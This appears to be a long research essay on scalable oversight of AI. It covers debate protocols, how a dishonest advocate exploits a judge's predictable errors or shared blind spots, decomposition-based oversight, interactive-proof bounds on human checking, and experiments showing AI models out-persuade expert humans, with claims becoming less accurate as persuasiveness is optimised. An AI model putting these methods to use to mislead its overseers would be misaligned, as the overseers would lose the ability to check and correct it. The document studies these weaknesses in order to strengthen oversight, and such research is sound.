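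Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in which two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never corrected the mistake because they didn't know what the judge was thinking. In a later debate on another question, a judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the liar.

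Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of when the honest side wins. In its simplest version, the world is a list of features, and the question asks for the value of some function f of them, between 0 and 1. Both advocates know all the features. They choose answers a₁ and a₂ at the same time and then take turns revealing features, N each. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise them. The judge finishes with an estimate f̂, the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features. The first advocate's reward is

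|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second advocate's reward is the same number with the opposite sign. The advocate closer to the judge's final belief wins, even if the other is closer to the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the best play by both advocates always leads to the true answer.

Debate promotes the truth if the answer depends on no more features than one advocate can reveal, because either advocate can then reveal all of them alone. With one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. One of the paper's examples is a claim that is true only if many separate things are true. Suppose a machine works only if all 20 of its parts work, each part has an independent 50% chance of working, and each advocate has ten turns. If every part does work, the advocate defending the machine can show the judge ten working parts, while the opponent spends its turns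 on irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know about the other ten parts, so it puts the chance that the machine works at 1 in 1,024.

Both advocates can foresee this verdict, so their best strategy is to answer that the machine almost certainly doesn't work. Neither then has a reason to contradict the other. This happens even though nobody has lied and the judge's arithmetic is correct.

But Kovařík and Carey's judge mistakenly treats the revealed features as if they were picked at random, when each advocate chose what to show. A more suspicious judge would notice that the opponent had ten turns and a strong incentive to point to a broken part but never did, and would infer that there wasn't one. So the example shows that a single predictable flaw in the judge can make a false answer the best strategy, but not that every judge with limited time must fail.

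Debate can also fail on questions where the last hidden fact could always reverse the answer, or where a misleading point takes longer to rebut than to make. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such failures by changing who speaks first. If the rewards change substantially, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Debates go better when each argument is independent evidence for one side or the other. The speaking order then has no effect, and if the advocates give their strongest evidence first, the judge can often stop early.

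An advocate that can't refute a misleading argument might still warn the judge to stop reading. But a dishonest advocate can give the same warning about an honest argument, so the rules must penalize false alarms. If a warning ends the debate and gives the advocate who issued it only a 25% chance of winning, misleading the judge succeeds 75% of the time, even when the opponent notices immediately. A higher chance of winning after a warning would give losing advocates a reason to end honest debates.

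### One wrong verdict at the bottom

Kovařík and Carey describe a judge who never misreads a fact that an advocate reveals. The theoretical claim about judge hacking in debate concerns a judge who makes such mistakes predictably. Judge hacking is most serious in what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call recursive debates, such as the prime-counting one, where the whole result can depend on the judge's ruling on one small claim.

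In that debate, Alice claimed that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25, and lost because the judge saw that 91 is 7 × 13. Suppose the judge instead firmly believes that 91 is prime. Alice can then count 91 as her extra prime. Bob challenges the false count at every step until the debate reaches 91, where the judge sides with Alice, and Bob loses despite playing perfectly.

A dishonest Bob can also defeat a true claim by finding just one number that the judge gets wrong. If the judge believes that 97 isn't prime, Bob can attack Alice's correct count of 25, keep choosing the range that contains 97, and win.

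Two judges who are each wrong in 1% of their checks can have opposite effects on Bob's training. The first makes mistakes at random, whatever the number. A dishonest Bob beats this judge in one debate out of 100, so training discourages him from attacking true counts. The second judge is always wrong about the number 97 and right about the other 99. Bob beats this judge every time by disputing 97, so training reinforces the attack. The judge's 1% error rate on individual numbers then leads to the wrong verdict on the total count in every such debate.

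An honest advocate can correct a judge's mistake if the judge can follow the reason for the correction. Bob could say that 91 is 7 × 13 and ask the judge to multiply. The mistake leads to a wrong verdict only if the judge still believes it after the explanation, or if the rules end the debate before Bob can explain. Developers could also rely on stability, as recent debate theory does. For example, the judge could be wrong about one or two numbers and still correctly accept the claim that there are fewer than 30 primes up to 100. But a single misconception that affects many of the checks could still lead the judge to reject the claim.

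*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the best recent theoretical reply to the fourth premise. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that each dishonest prover can be defeated by some strategy, which may depend in a complicated way on the prover's own strategy. The newer protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every question, not just on average. If the claim being debated is correct, one debater, Alice, can always win by breaking it down honestly, whatever her opponent Bob does. If it is incorrect, Bob wins with overwhelming probability by following the rules, whatever Alice does.

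This is a strong answer to the worry that an opponent can't keep up with a clever liar, but it doesn't correct the judge's own errors. If the human judgments that a debate ultimately relies on are predictably wrong, honest play can reliably lead to the wrong verdict. The paper says that all earlier debate theory shares a "black-box judgment assumption", roughly that a protocol can ask for human judgments without any account of how people reach them. It concludes that theorists will have to relax this assumption to improve debate protocols further.

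### Judges that imitate people

The fifth premise extends the argument from people to models. A model that perfectly imitated a person would give that person's verdict on every input, including those that mislead the person. Real imitators are imperfect, and Irving and Askell note that a learned model of human judgment will be accurate only where developers have applicable data.

Suppose developers train a model to imitate a person's verdicts about ordinary answers. The person would fall for a certain kind of argument but has never encountered it, so the records contain no example. A model could match every recorded verdict whether or not it shares this weakness, and developers couldn't tell which from the data. A model that matches every verdict could also have a weakness that no person has.

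Testing on a larger number of ordinary inputs is only a limited help. If one ordinary input in a million misleads the imitator, a test with 100,000 of them will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Passing the test is good evidence that the imitator is rarely misled in ordinary use, but it gives little assurance against an advocate that searches for the rare inputs that do mislead it.

Strictly speaking, the premise is too strong, because an imitator may not inherit a particular human error. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* looks for an advantage in such differences by combining human and AI judgment. Developers can also attack an imitator millions of times and repair the errors they find before the advocate can exploit them, which they can't do with a person. But the sceptic's argument requires only that some exploitable error remain, whether copied or new, and an advocate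 with access to the imitator can practise on it just as often. An imitator that starts afresh each time also won't grow suspicious by the hundredth attempt, as a person might, unless developers train it to.

Adding more imitators doesn't solve the problem if they all copy the same person, because they would all share that person's misconceptions, as in the last column of the panel table. This matters for iterated amplification, a relative of debate in which people break hard questions into easier ones and models learn to do the same. The result would be like a huge organisation staffed by imitated humans, and a convincing mistake could pass from one copy to another.

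Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, accepts that people behave badly on some inputs and that reasoning well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He still expects idealised people to do better than real ones, because an imitated person in a safe setting could choose which experiences to have and put off the dangerous ones until ready. Christiano admits that the idealisation might go wrong, since an imitated person might conclude that they are living in a simulation and change their behaviour, or act in their own interest instead of the real person's.

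This defence works better for an imitated person thinking a question through alone than for one judging an advocate, who must read what the advocate submits and can't wait until they feel ready. Christiano therefore wants the people who train such systems to have both better preparation and methods that still work when people fail, because he thinks most human weaknesses can't be removed.

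## The case for overseers who check claims instead of weighing arguments

Christiano wants methods that still work when people fail, which suggests another way to protect an overseer. Someone who is easy to persuade can still judge soundly if the verdict depends on checks whose results don't change with the quality of the argument. In the prime-counting debate, Alice might argue brilliantly that 91 is prime, but a judge who multiplies 7 by 13 will still get 91 and see that she is wrong.

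### Testimony and claims that a judge can test

Testimony is a statement that people believe because of who makes it or how well the speaker words it. Suppose an AI system reports that a clinical trial found no side effects. A judge who accepts this because the system sounds well informed is relying on testimony. The judge could instead check the claim by opening the trial report and finding where it states that result. A judge can also repeat a calculation, or refute a general rule with one counterexample.

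Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if it lies outside the field, where the novice may be able to tell. An argument justifies its conclusion directly when the listener has good reason to believe the premises and that they support the conclusion. Novices can seldom judge an argument this way, because many of an expert's premises are esoteric. They can still judge indirectly, from how the experts perform. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more.

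A persuasive AI system can fake this indirect evidence. Goldman admits that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Counting rebuttals is also risky, because a novice may not be able to tell a real rebuttal from a reply that only sounds like one. Agreement among many experts adds little if they all take their views from one leader.

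Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as code. A small trusted core does the checking, so nobody has to trust the proof or whoever wrote it (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). Mathematicians value this because no researcher can verify every result, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or from a system trying to deceive people. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended, so someone still has to decide that.

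### Splitting a question into harmless pieces

Most questions don't come with a proof that a program can check. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* proposes breaking these questions up until each piece is too simple to mislead anyone. A series of messages that makes one overseer stop behaving cooperatively would also work on copies of that person, so Christiano wants the copies to divide the messages among themselves so that none of them reads the whole series.

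For example, one copy might receive only the question "When did [a] happen?", with a label in place of the event. This could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who picks questions at random would pick Q. A piece that comes up in answering many different questions is more probable than any one of them, so it is simpler. If each question splits into 16 pieces, a piece is simpler than the original as long as it could have come from at least 32 equally likely questions.

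The plan works if even the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the pieces that people read. Christiano suggests looking for simple attacks by brute force. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and Christiano guesses that deliberately looking for attacks might make the search ten to a thousand times as efficient. Going by intuition rather than measurement, Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and unsure in between.

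William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, named this approach low-bandwidth oversight. Each overseer handles only inputs from a limited set. Christiano's two figures correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as possible, and can use common sense but is more exposed to corrupting arguments.

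Because the number of possible inputs is limited, developers could in principle record a person's answer to each one and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

Questions that seem harmless on their own can still produce a harmful system when their answers are combined. Suppose one copy works out what the user's values are and another works out which action is best according to those values. Together they form a system that single-mindedly pursues a possibly mistaken idea of what the user wants.

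### What gets lost in the split

Bilingual people translate a French sentence by reading all of it, and they can't fully explain how they do it. If the work is split so that nobody reads the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the overseer may know no French and can only suggest a dictionary. Christiano, who credits the example to Wei Dai, accepts this loss. His "impoverished overseer" can answer only the billion most common questions. It would have to get other skills from outside sources, such as human translators, and weigh their help against the risk of being misled.

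Some judgments can be broken into smaller claims more easily than one might expect. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows and the judge may look at only one pixel. The claim that the image shows a cat leads to a claim about pointy ears, then to one about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and eventually to a claim about that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily.

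Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested splitting on a larger scale. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. The judges never saw the review, and each step went to judges who hadn't seen the other steps. A claim passed only if every step seemed likely enough.

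Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When the researchers chose the passing standard afterwards to keep false claims out, one of 25 false claims passed, but 14 of 24 true ones failed. Under a simpler standard, which required about three-quarters of the judges to rate each step more likely than not, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings.

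Real quotations sometimes misled the judges. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence of their age was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a banned film's political message had spread. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was glad because of its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

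### Turning passed checks into a guarantee

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many checks are enough when the person doing them makes mistakes. A language model makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. One failed check rejects the claim, and only a sufficient number of passes leads to acceptance. The guarantee depends on two bounds for each round:

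- **False passes:** a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q.
- **Human errors:** the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c.

In the worst case, every mistake by the person lets a false claim through. The probability that a false claim survives the round is therefore at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the person divides the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. If the person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model answers.

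Suppose a false claim has at most a 30% chance of passing a check that a person performs correctly. If the person never makes a mistake, the claim has at most about a 0.2% chance of passing five independent checks. If the person performs only 90% of checks correctly, the upper bound rises to 37% for one check and about 0.7% for five. To guarantee that fewer than 1% of false claims are accepted, this person needs five checks, because four only lower the bound to about 1.9%.

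But a true claim also has to pass all five checks, so even if the model answers every question well, the guaranteed probability of acceptance is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the person performed 98% of checks correctly, four checks would be enough, and a true claim would be accepted at least 92% of the time. Making each check easier therefore helps more here than adding another.

The proof doesn't assume that the checks are independent, but q has to hold in every round, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If all five checks rely on the same faulty database, a false claim that passes the first because of a database error will pass the other four too. The probability that a false claim passes all five can then stay at 0.3, and the last four passes should add nothing to the score.

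Even a small shared blind spot limits how much extra checks help. In each row below, 30% of false claims survive one check, but some of them fall in a blind spot that all five checks share. The checks are independent for all other claims, and the person makes no mistakes.

| False claims in the shared blind spot | Survive one check | Survive five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 30% | 1.2% |
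| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

These figures assume that false claims arise at random. An advocate that knows about the blind spot can limit its claims to those inside it, and all of them will pass.

Several easy checks can be safer than one complete check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. Redoing the multiplication would expose any error, but they assume that a person does this correctly only about 94% of the time, so a false result could get through 6% of the time. A quick random test misses a wrong result up to half the time, but five such tests together miss it at most about 3% of the time. No study has measured how reliably people perform either kind of check.

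### When the answers steer the next question

People normally choose their next question in light of the last answer, which gives the model some control over what they check. A dishonest model could draw attention to the sound parts of its work. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by mixing in questions that the conversation can't influence. In each round, the person draws a question at random from a list written in advance with probability λ, and otherwise asks whatever seems useful. If a random question exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, then

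q = 1 − λρ,

even if the other questions expose nothing. The model sees only the question and can't tell how the person chose it.

One example is a schedule for a ten-session conference, which the model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements, including that no speaker is in two sessions at once. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, correctly checking those two sessions exposes the conflict, whatever the model answers.

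But if this is the schedule's only conflict, a random question has just a 1% chance of finding it. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly and the limit on false acceptance is 5%, the schedule must pass 332 checks before it is accepted. If only a fifth of the questions are random, it must pass 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would find the conflict sooner.

Random checks are a poor defence against a single decisive flaw. The spot checks that Chen and colleagues propose work only when a few wrong answers can't change the result. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no method with a single advocate can efficiently verify every computation that relies on human judgment.

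### Deciding what to check

Many important judgments can't be checked easily. Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to claims with a definite truth value and accessible evidence. This leaves out contested judgments, creative work, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Overseers who must decide whether a research plan is wise can check little of it by repeating calculations.

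Questioning the model more closely may not help either. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 67% of its right ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones.

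The advocate may also influence what the judge checks by leaving things out. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave model judges a full reference answer and a candidate answer that omitted half of it. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of these candidate answers as incomplete when it checked the claims they contained, but 87% when it looked in them for each claim from the reference answer. Checking the candidate's own claims worked well when the candidate repeated a common misconception, because the error was among the claims being checked.

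An overseer of a stronger system usually has no reference answer to check against. A debate opponent could point out what the system's answer leaves out, but some model judges stop checking for themselves once a critic has commented.

Finally, overseers need judgment to choose the checks and combine their results. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave model judges evidence on both sides of a claim, and they often returned a one-sided verdict even though the instructions let them report a conflict. Listing the evidence for and against before ruling corrected 42% to 55% of these errors, depending on the judge. But it also made one judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, report nonexistent conflicts in 20% of one-sided cases, up from 9%.

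An advocate can argue about which checks matter as well as about the answer. The conference organiser avoids this by writing the list of checks before the model says anything about the schedule, but that requires knowing in advance what requirements a good answer must meet.

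## How well AI systems change people's minds

An advocate that argues about which checks matter needs to be persuasive, and researchers have now measured how persuasive AI systems are. Most of their experiments concern political opinions, votes or donations, so there is no answer key for calculating a misleading rate or a correction rate. But they do show how much an AI system can influence a person in one conversation, and what makes it persuasive.

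### A contest with expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against the best human persuaders they could recruit. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners, and publicly registered their plans before collecting data.

In the first three experiments, listeners in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell listeners which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

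The weakest opponents were ordinary online workers. To find better ones, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 workers and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for and had three weeks' notice. In each of these three groups, the best persuader won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus per conversation that grew with their effect relative to the AI's.

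| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
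| AI models | 6 | An instruction to supply information | 12.9 points |

The AI models beat every group on all ten policies. Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second.

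The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Listeners talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per listener over the control group, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence. A later revision changes the figures to 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a £1 bonus may be weak evidence about real donations.

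The format also favored the AI. The debates took place in text between strangers, nobody could paste in prepared answers, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A trusted colleague arguing in person might be more persuasive than these human debaters. But many overseers also read an AI system's arguments as text on a screen.

### More information, faster

In the first experiment, an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

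The cap also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned from it both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

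This is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on speed and length, because the researchers varied both directly. The evidence about factual claims is weaker. A shorter message leaves out explanations, examples and replies to objections as well as facts, and the 89% figure comes from comparing a handful of group averages. The coached debaters also made 50% more claims than before without becoming measurably more persuasive, though they still made far fewer than the AI's 37.

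The idea that AI persuades mainly through information came from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues and collected nearly 77,000 responses. The researchers gave the models different instructions, some drawn from theories of persuasion. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

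Tailoring arguments to the individual added surprisingly little, less than half a point on average. Some models received the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others were trained on data that also included age, gender and party.

A chat with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from the chatbot answering each person's particular objections and how much from it saying far more than 200 words.

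The most effective approach looks like rational persuasion if the facts it uses are true and relevant. A filter for manipulative language would let it through.

### Training a model to persuade

Sceptics of human oversight expect a strong optimiser to search for whatever gets a favourable verdict from its overseers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues included a small version of that search in their 2025 project. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

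Choosing among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Training models only to copy 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect. For leading commercial models, choosing among replies added only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because the replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

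Larger models were also more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. A developer therefore can't infer how persuasive a model will be from its size or its skill at other tasks. The gap between an AI system and its overseer can also widen in arguing ability while staying the same at the task being overseen.

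The experiment shows that optimisation can increase persuasiveness, but not where the improvement stops. Its search of twelve candidates was tiny compared with a full training run, and a three-point gain is far short of the ability to convince anyone of anything.

### Persuasive and less accurate

The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 project also systematically made their claims less accurate. This finding comes from an automated check of 466,769 claims, using a method that professional fact-checkers helped validate. A plausible reason is that a model made to produce many facts runs out of good ones. The abstract doesn't establish that the errors themselves persuaded people, and they may have been a by-product of producing so many facts.

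Hackenburg and colleagues found more mixed results in the 2026 contest, where some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. How much this matters for oversight depends on whether the overseer can tell true claims from false ones. If it can, false claims make a model's case less persuasive, and training discourages the model from making them. If it can't, each extra claim may help the model persuade, whether or not the claim is true.

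Telling AI models to be truthful does not fully prevent inaccuracies. In a *Nature* study of voters, models given this instruction still spread inaccuracies, and did so unevenly. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know".

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 5,800 people took part, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, and another 500 discussed a local ballot measure in the United States. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Can Shift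 Voter Preferences* gives the American shift as nearly four points, with larger ones in Canada and Poland, and 10 to 15 points on the ballot measure, which concerned legalising psychedelics. People probably move further on an issue they have seldom thought about than on a candidate they have heard about for months. If so, the ballot measure result is a better guide than the candidate results to how far an overseer would move on an unfamiliar technical question.

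### Why earlier studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared how persuasive messages from language models and from people were, and found practically no difference. The pooled effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Excluding studies that weren't peer reviewed didn't change the result.

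The tie in the meta-analysis is an average over very different experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that the meta-analysis covers only seven studies, from 2023 to 2025, and that much of the variation between them came from the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Writing quickly is little advantage in a single message, since a person can spend an hour on it. The meta-analysis is therefore compatible with the 2026 contest, where newer models talked live to their listeners. This suggests that overseers may be safer judging a single written submission than holding an open-ended conversation, though they then can't ask questions.

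### People argue back less against an AI

Unlike listeners in the 2026 contest, overseers usually know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments Tomaino ran with S. Jung, which found that this knowledge made people less guarded.

Tomaino and Jung had participants discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or in the evening. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

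The explanation seems to be that people see no point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance. We look for objections when a person disagrees with us because we want to win them over, and we look less hard when we don't have that motive.

The result counts against the assumption that an "AI" label will make a judge more careful. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But exercise times are a low-stakes subject, and overseers have a better reason to object, because their job is to find flaws.

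### Small effects outside the laboratory

In autumn 2026, several writers looked for evidence that AI persuasion was affecting politics and found little. One might expect such effects by now if AI systems out-argue world-champion debaters.

Part of the explanation may be that opinions drift back toward where they started. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, a median of ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about five months for the others. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. When listeners to the charity appeals received a new £1 to share, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect.

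More of the persuasive effect remains after shorter periods. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift among American voters remained some weeks later. Linch cites a 2024 study in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

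Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Experiments skip this step by paying people to take part. Outside experiments, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*.

American campaigns met the same problem in the 2026 midterm elections. Some used chatbots to text voters, which can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. The savings from using AI are also too small to transform an election. Simon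 cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

Tadepalli also looks for effects in election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because many things affect elections and the effect of advertisements may differ from that of conversations. Tadepalli's other example is OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns scored above two on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. But that report describes older models, and low reach doesn't show whether the posts would have persuaded people who read them.

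Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional in persuasive ability, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. However, Linch is rating a much broader ability that includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. An AI system could be poor at most of these and still be excellent at arguing a case to someone who has agreed to read it.

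A field case in Linch's own article supports this reading. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts seem to have changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in a similar test, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim, so their success isn't a measure of argument alone. Still, the effect appeared outside a laboratory, with an audience that had come to listen.

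### When the listener is an overseer

Overseers have to read what the AI system produces. They can't leave 98% of messages unanswered, so they lack the main protection that voters have. On this point, the experiments are a better guide to oversight than the elections are.

The effects of persuasion fade over time, but this protects overseers less than it might seem to. A rating given during training becomes a reward straight away, and the system learns from it even if the rater later changes their mind. Decisions about whether to release a model can take longer, and a developer could ask reviewers for their verdict again after a break. But more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so the break would have to be long.

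In other ways, overseers are better placed than the people in these studies. Hackenburg and colleagues paid listeners about £12 an hour whatever they ended up believing. Listeners who became more favourable to the monarchy lost nothing and had made no mistake. An overseer's employer can pay for correct verdicts. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, where listeners' earnings depended on their answers to quiz questions. When a question has a correct answer, the truth may also give an honest advocate an advantage that neither side has in an argument about the monarchy. A 12.9-point shift in opinion therefore can't be converted into a rate of wrong verdicts.

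Knowing more about an issue may help people resist AI persuasion a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. All of them were members of the public, though, so they differed much less in knowledge than a layperson and a specialist would.

An overseer can also check claims, but this takes a lot of time when an advocate wins by making many of them. With 37 claims in 14 minutes, the overseer has about 23 seconds to read and check each one. Suppose four of the 37 are false and the overseer has time to check five at random. There is a 54% chance that all five are true, and the overseer may then trust the other 32, including the four false ones, more than before. Checking works better if the overseer picks out the claims the conclusion depends on and checks only those, or if the advocate has to identify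 them in advance.

Nobody opposed the persuader in any of these conversations, so they were closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent that could raise objections as quickly as the persuader made claims would remove the persuader's advantage in quantity, but the judge would have twice as much to read.

Developers can limit the quantity directly by capping the length of an advocate's messages, as many debate experiments already do. In the second experiment of 2026, such a cap removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, but the AI and the debaters each still moved listeners by nearly ten points.

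## Human judges in debate experiments

Unlike most of the persuasion studies, debate experiments with human judges both use questions with known answers and give each advocate an opponent. Since 2022, their results have gone from showing no benefit from debate to showing a fairly consistent one, though its size depends heavily on what the judge lacks and how the advocates argue.

### Questions about a text the judge can't read

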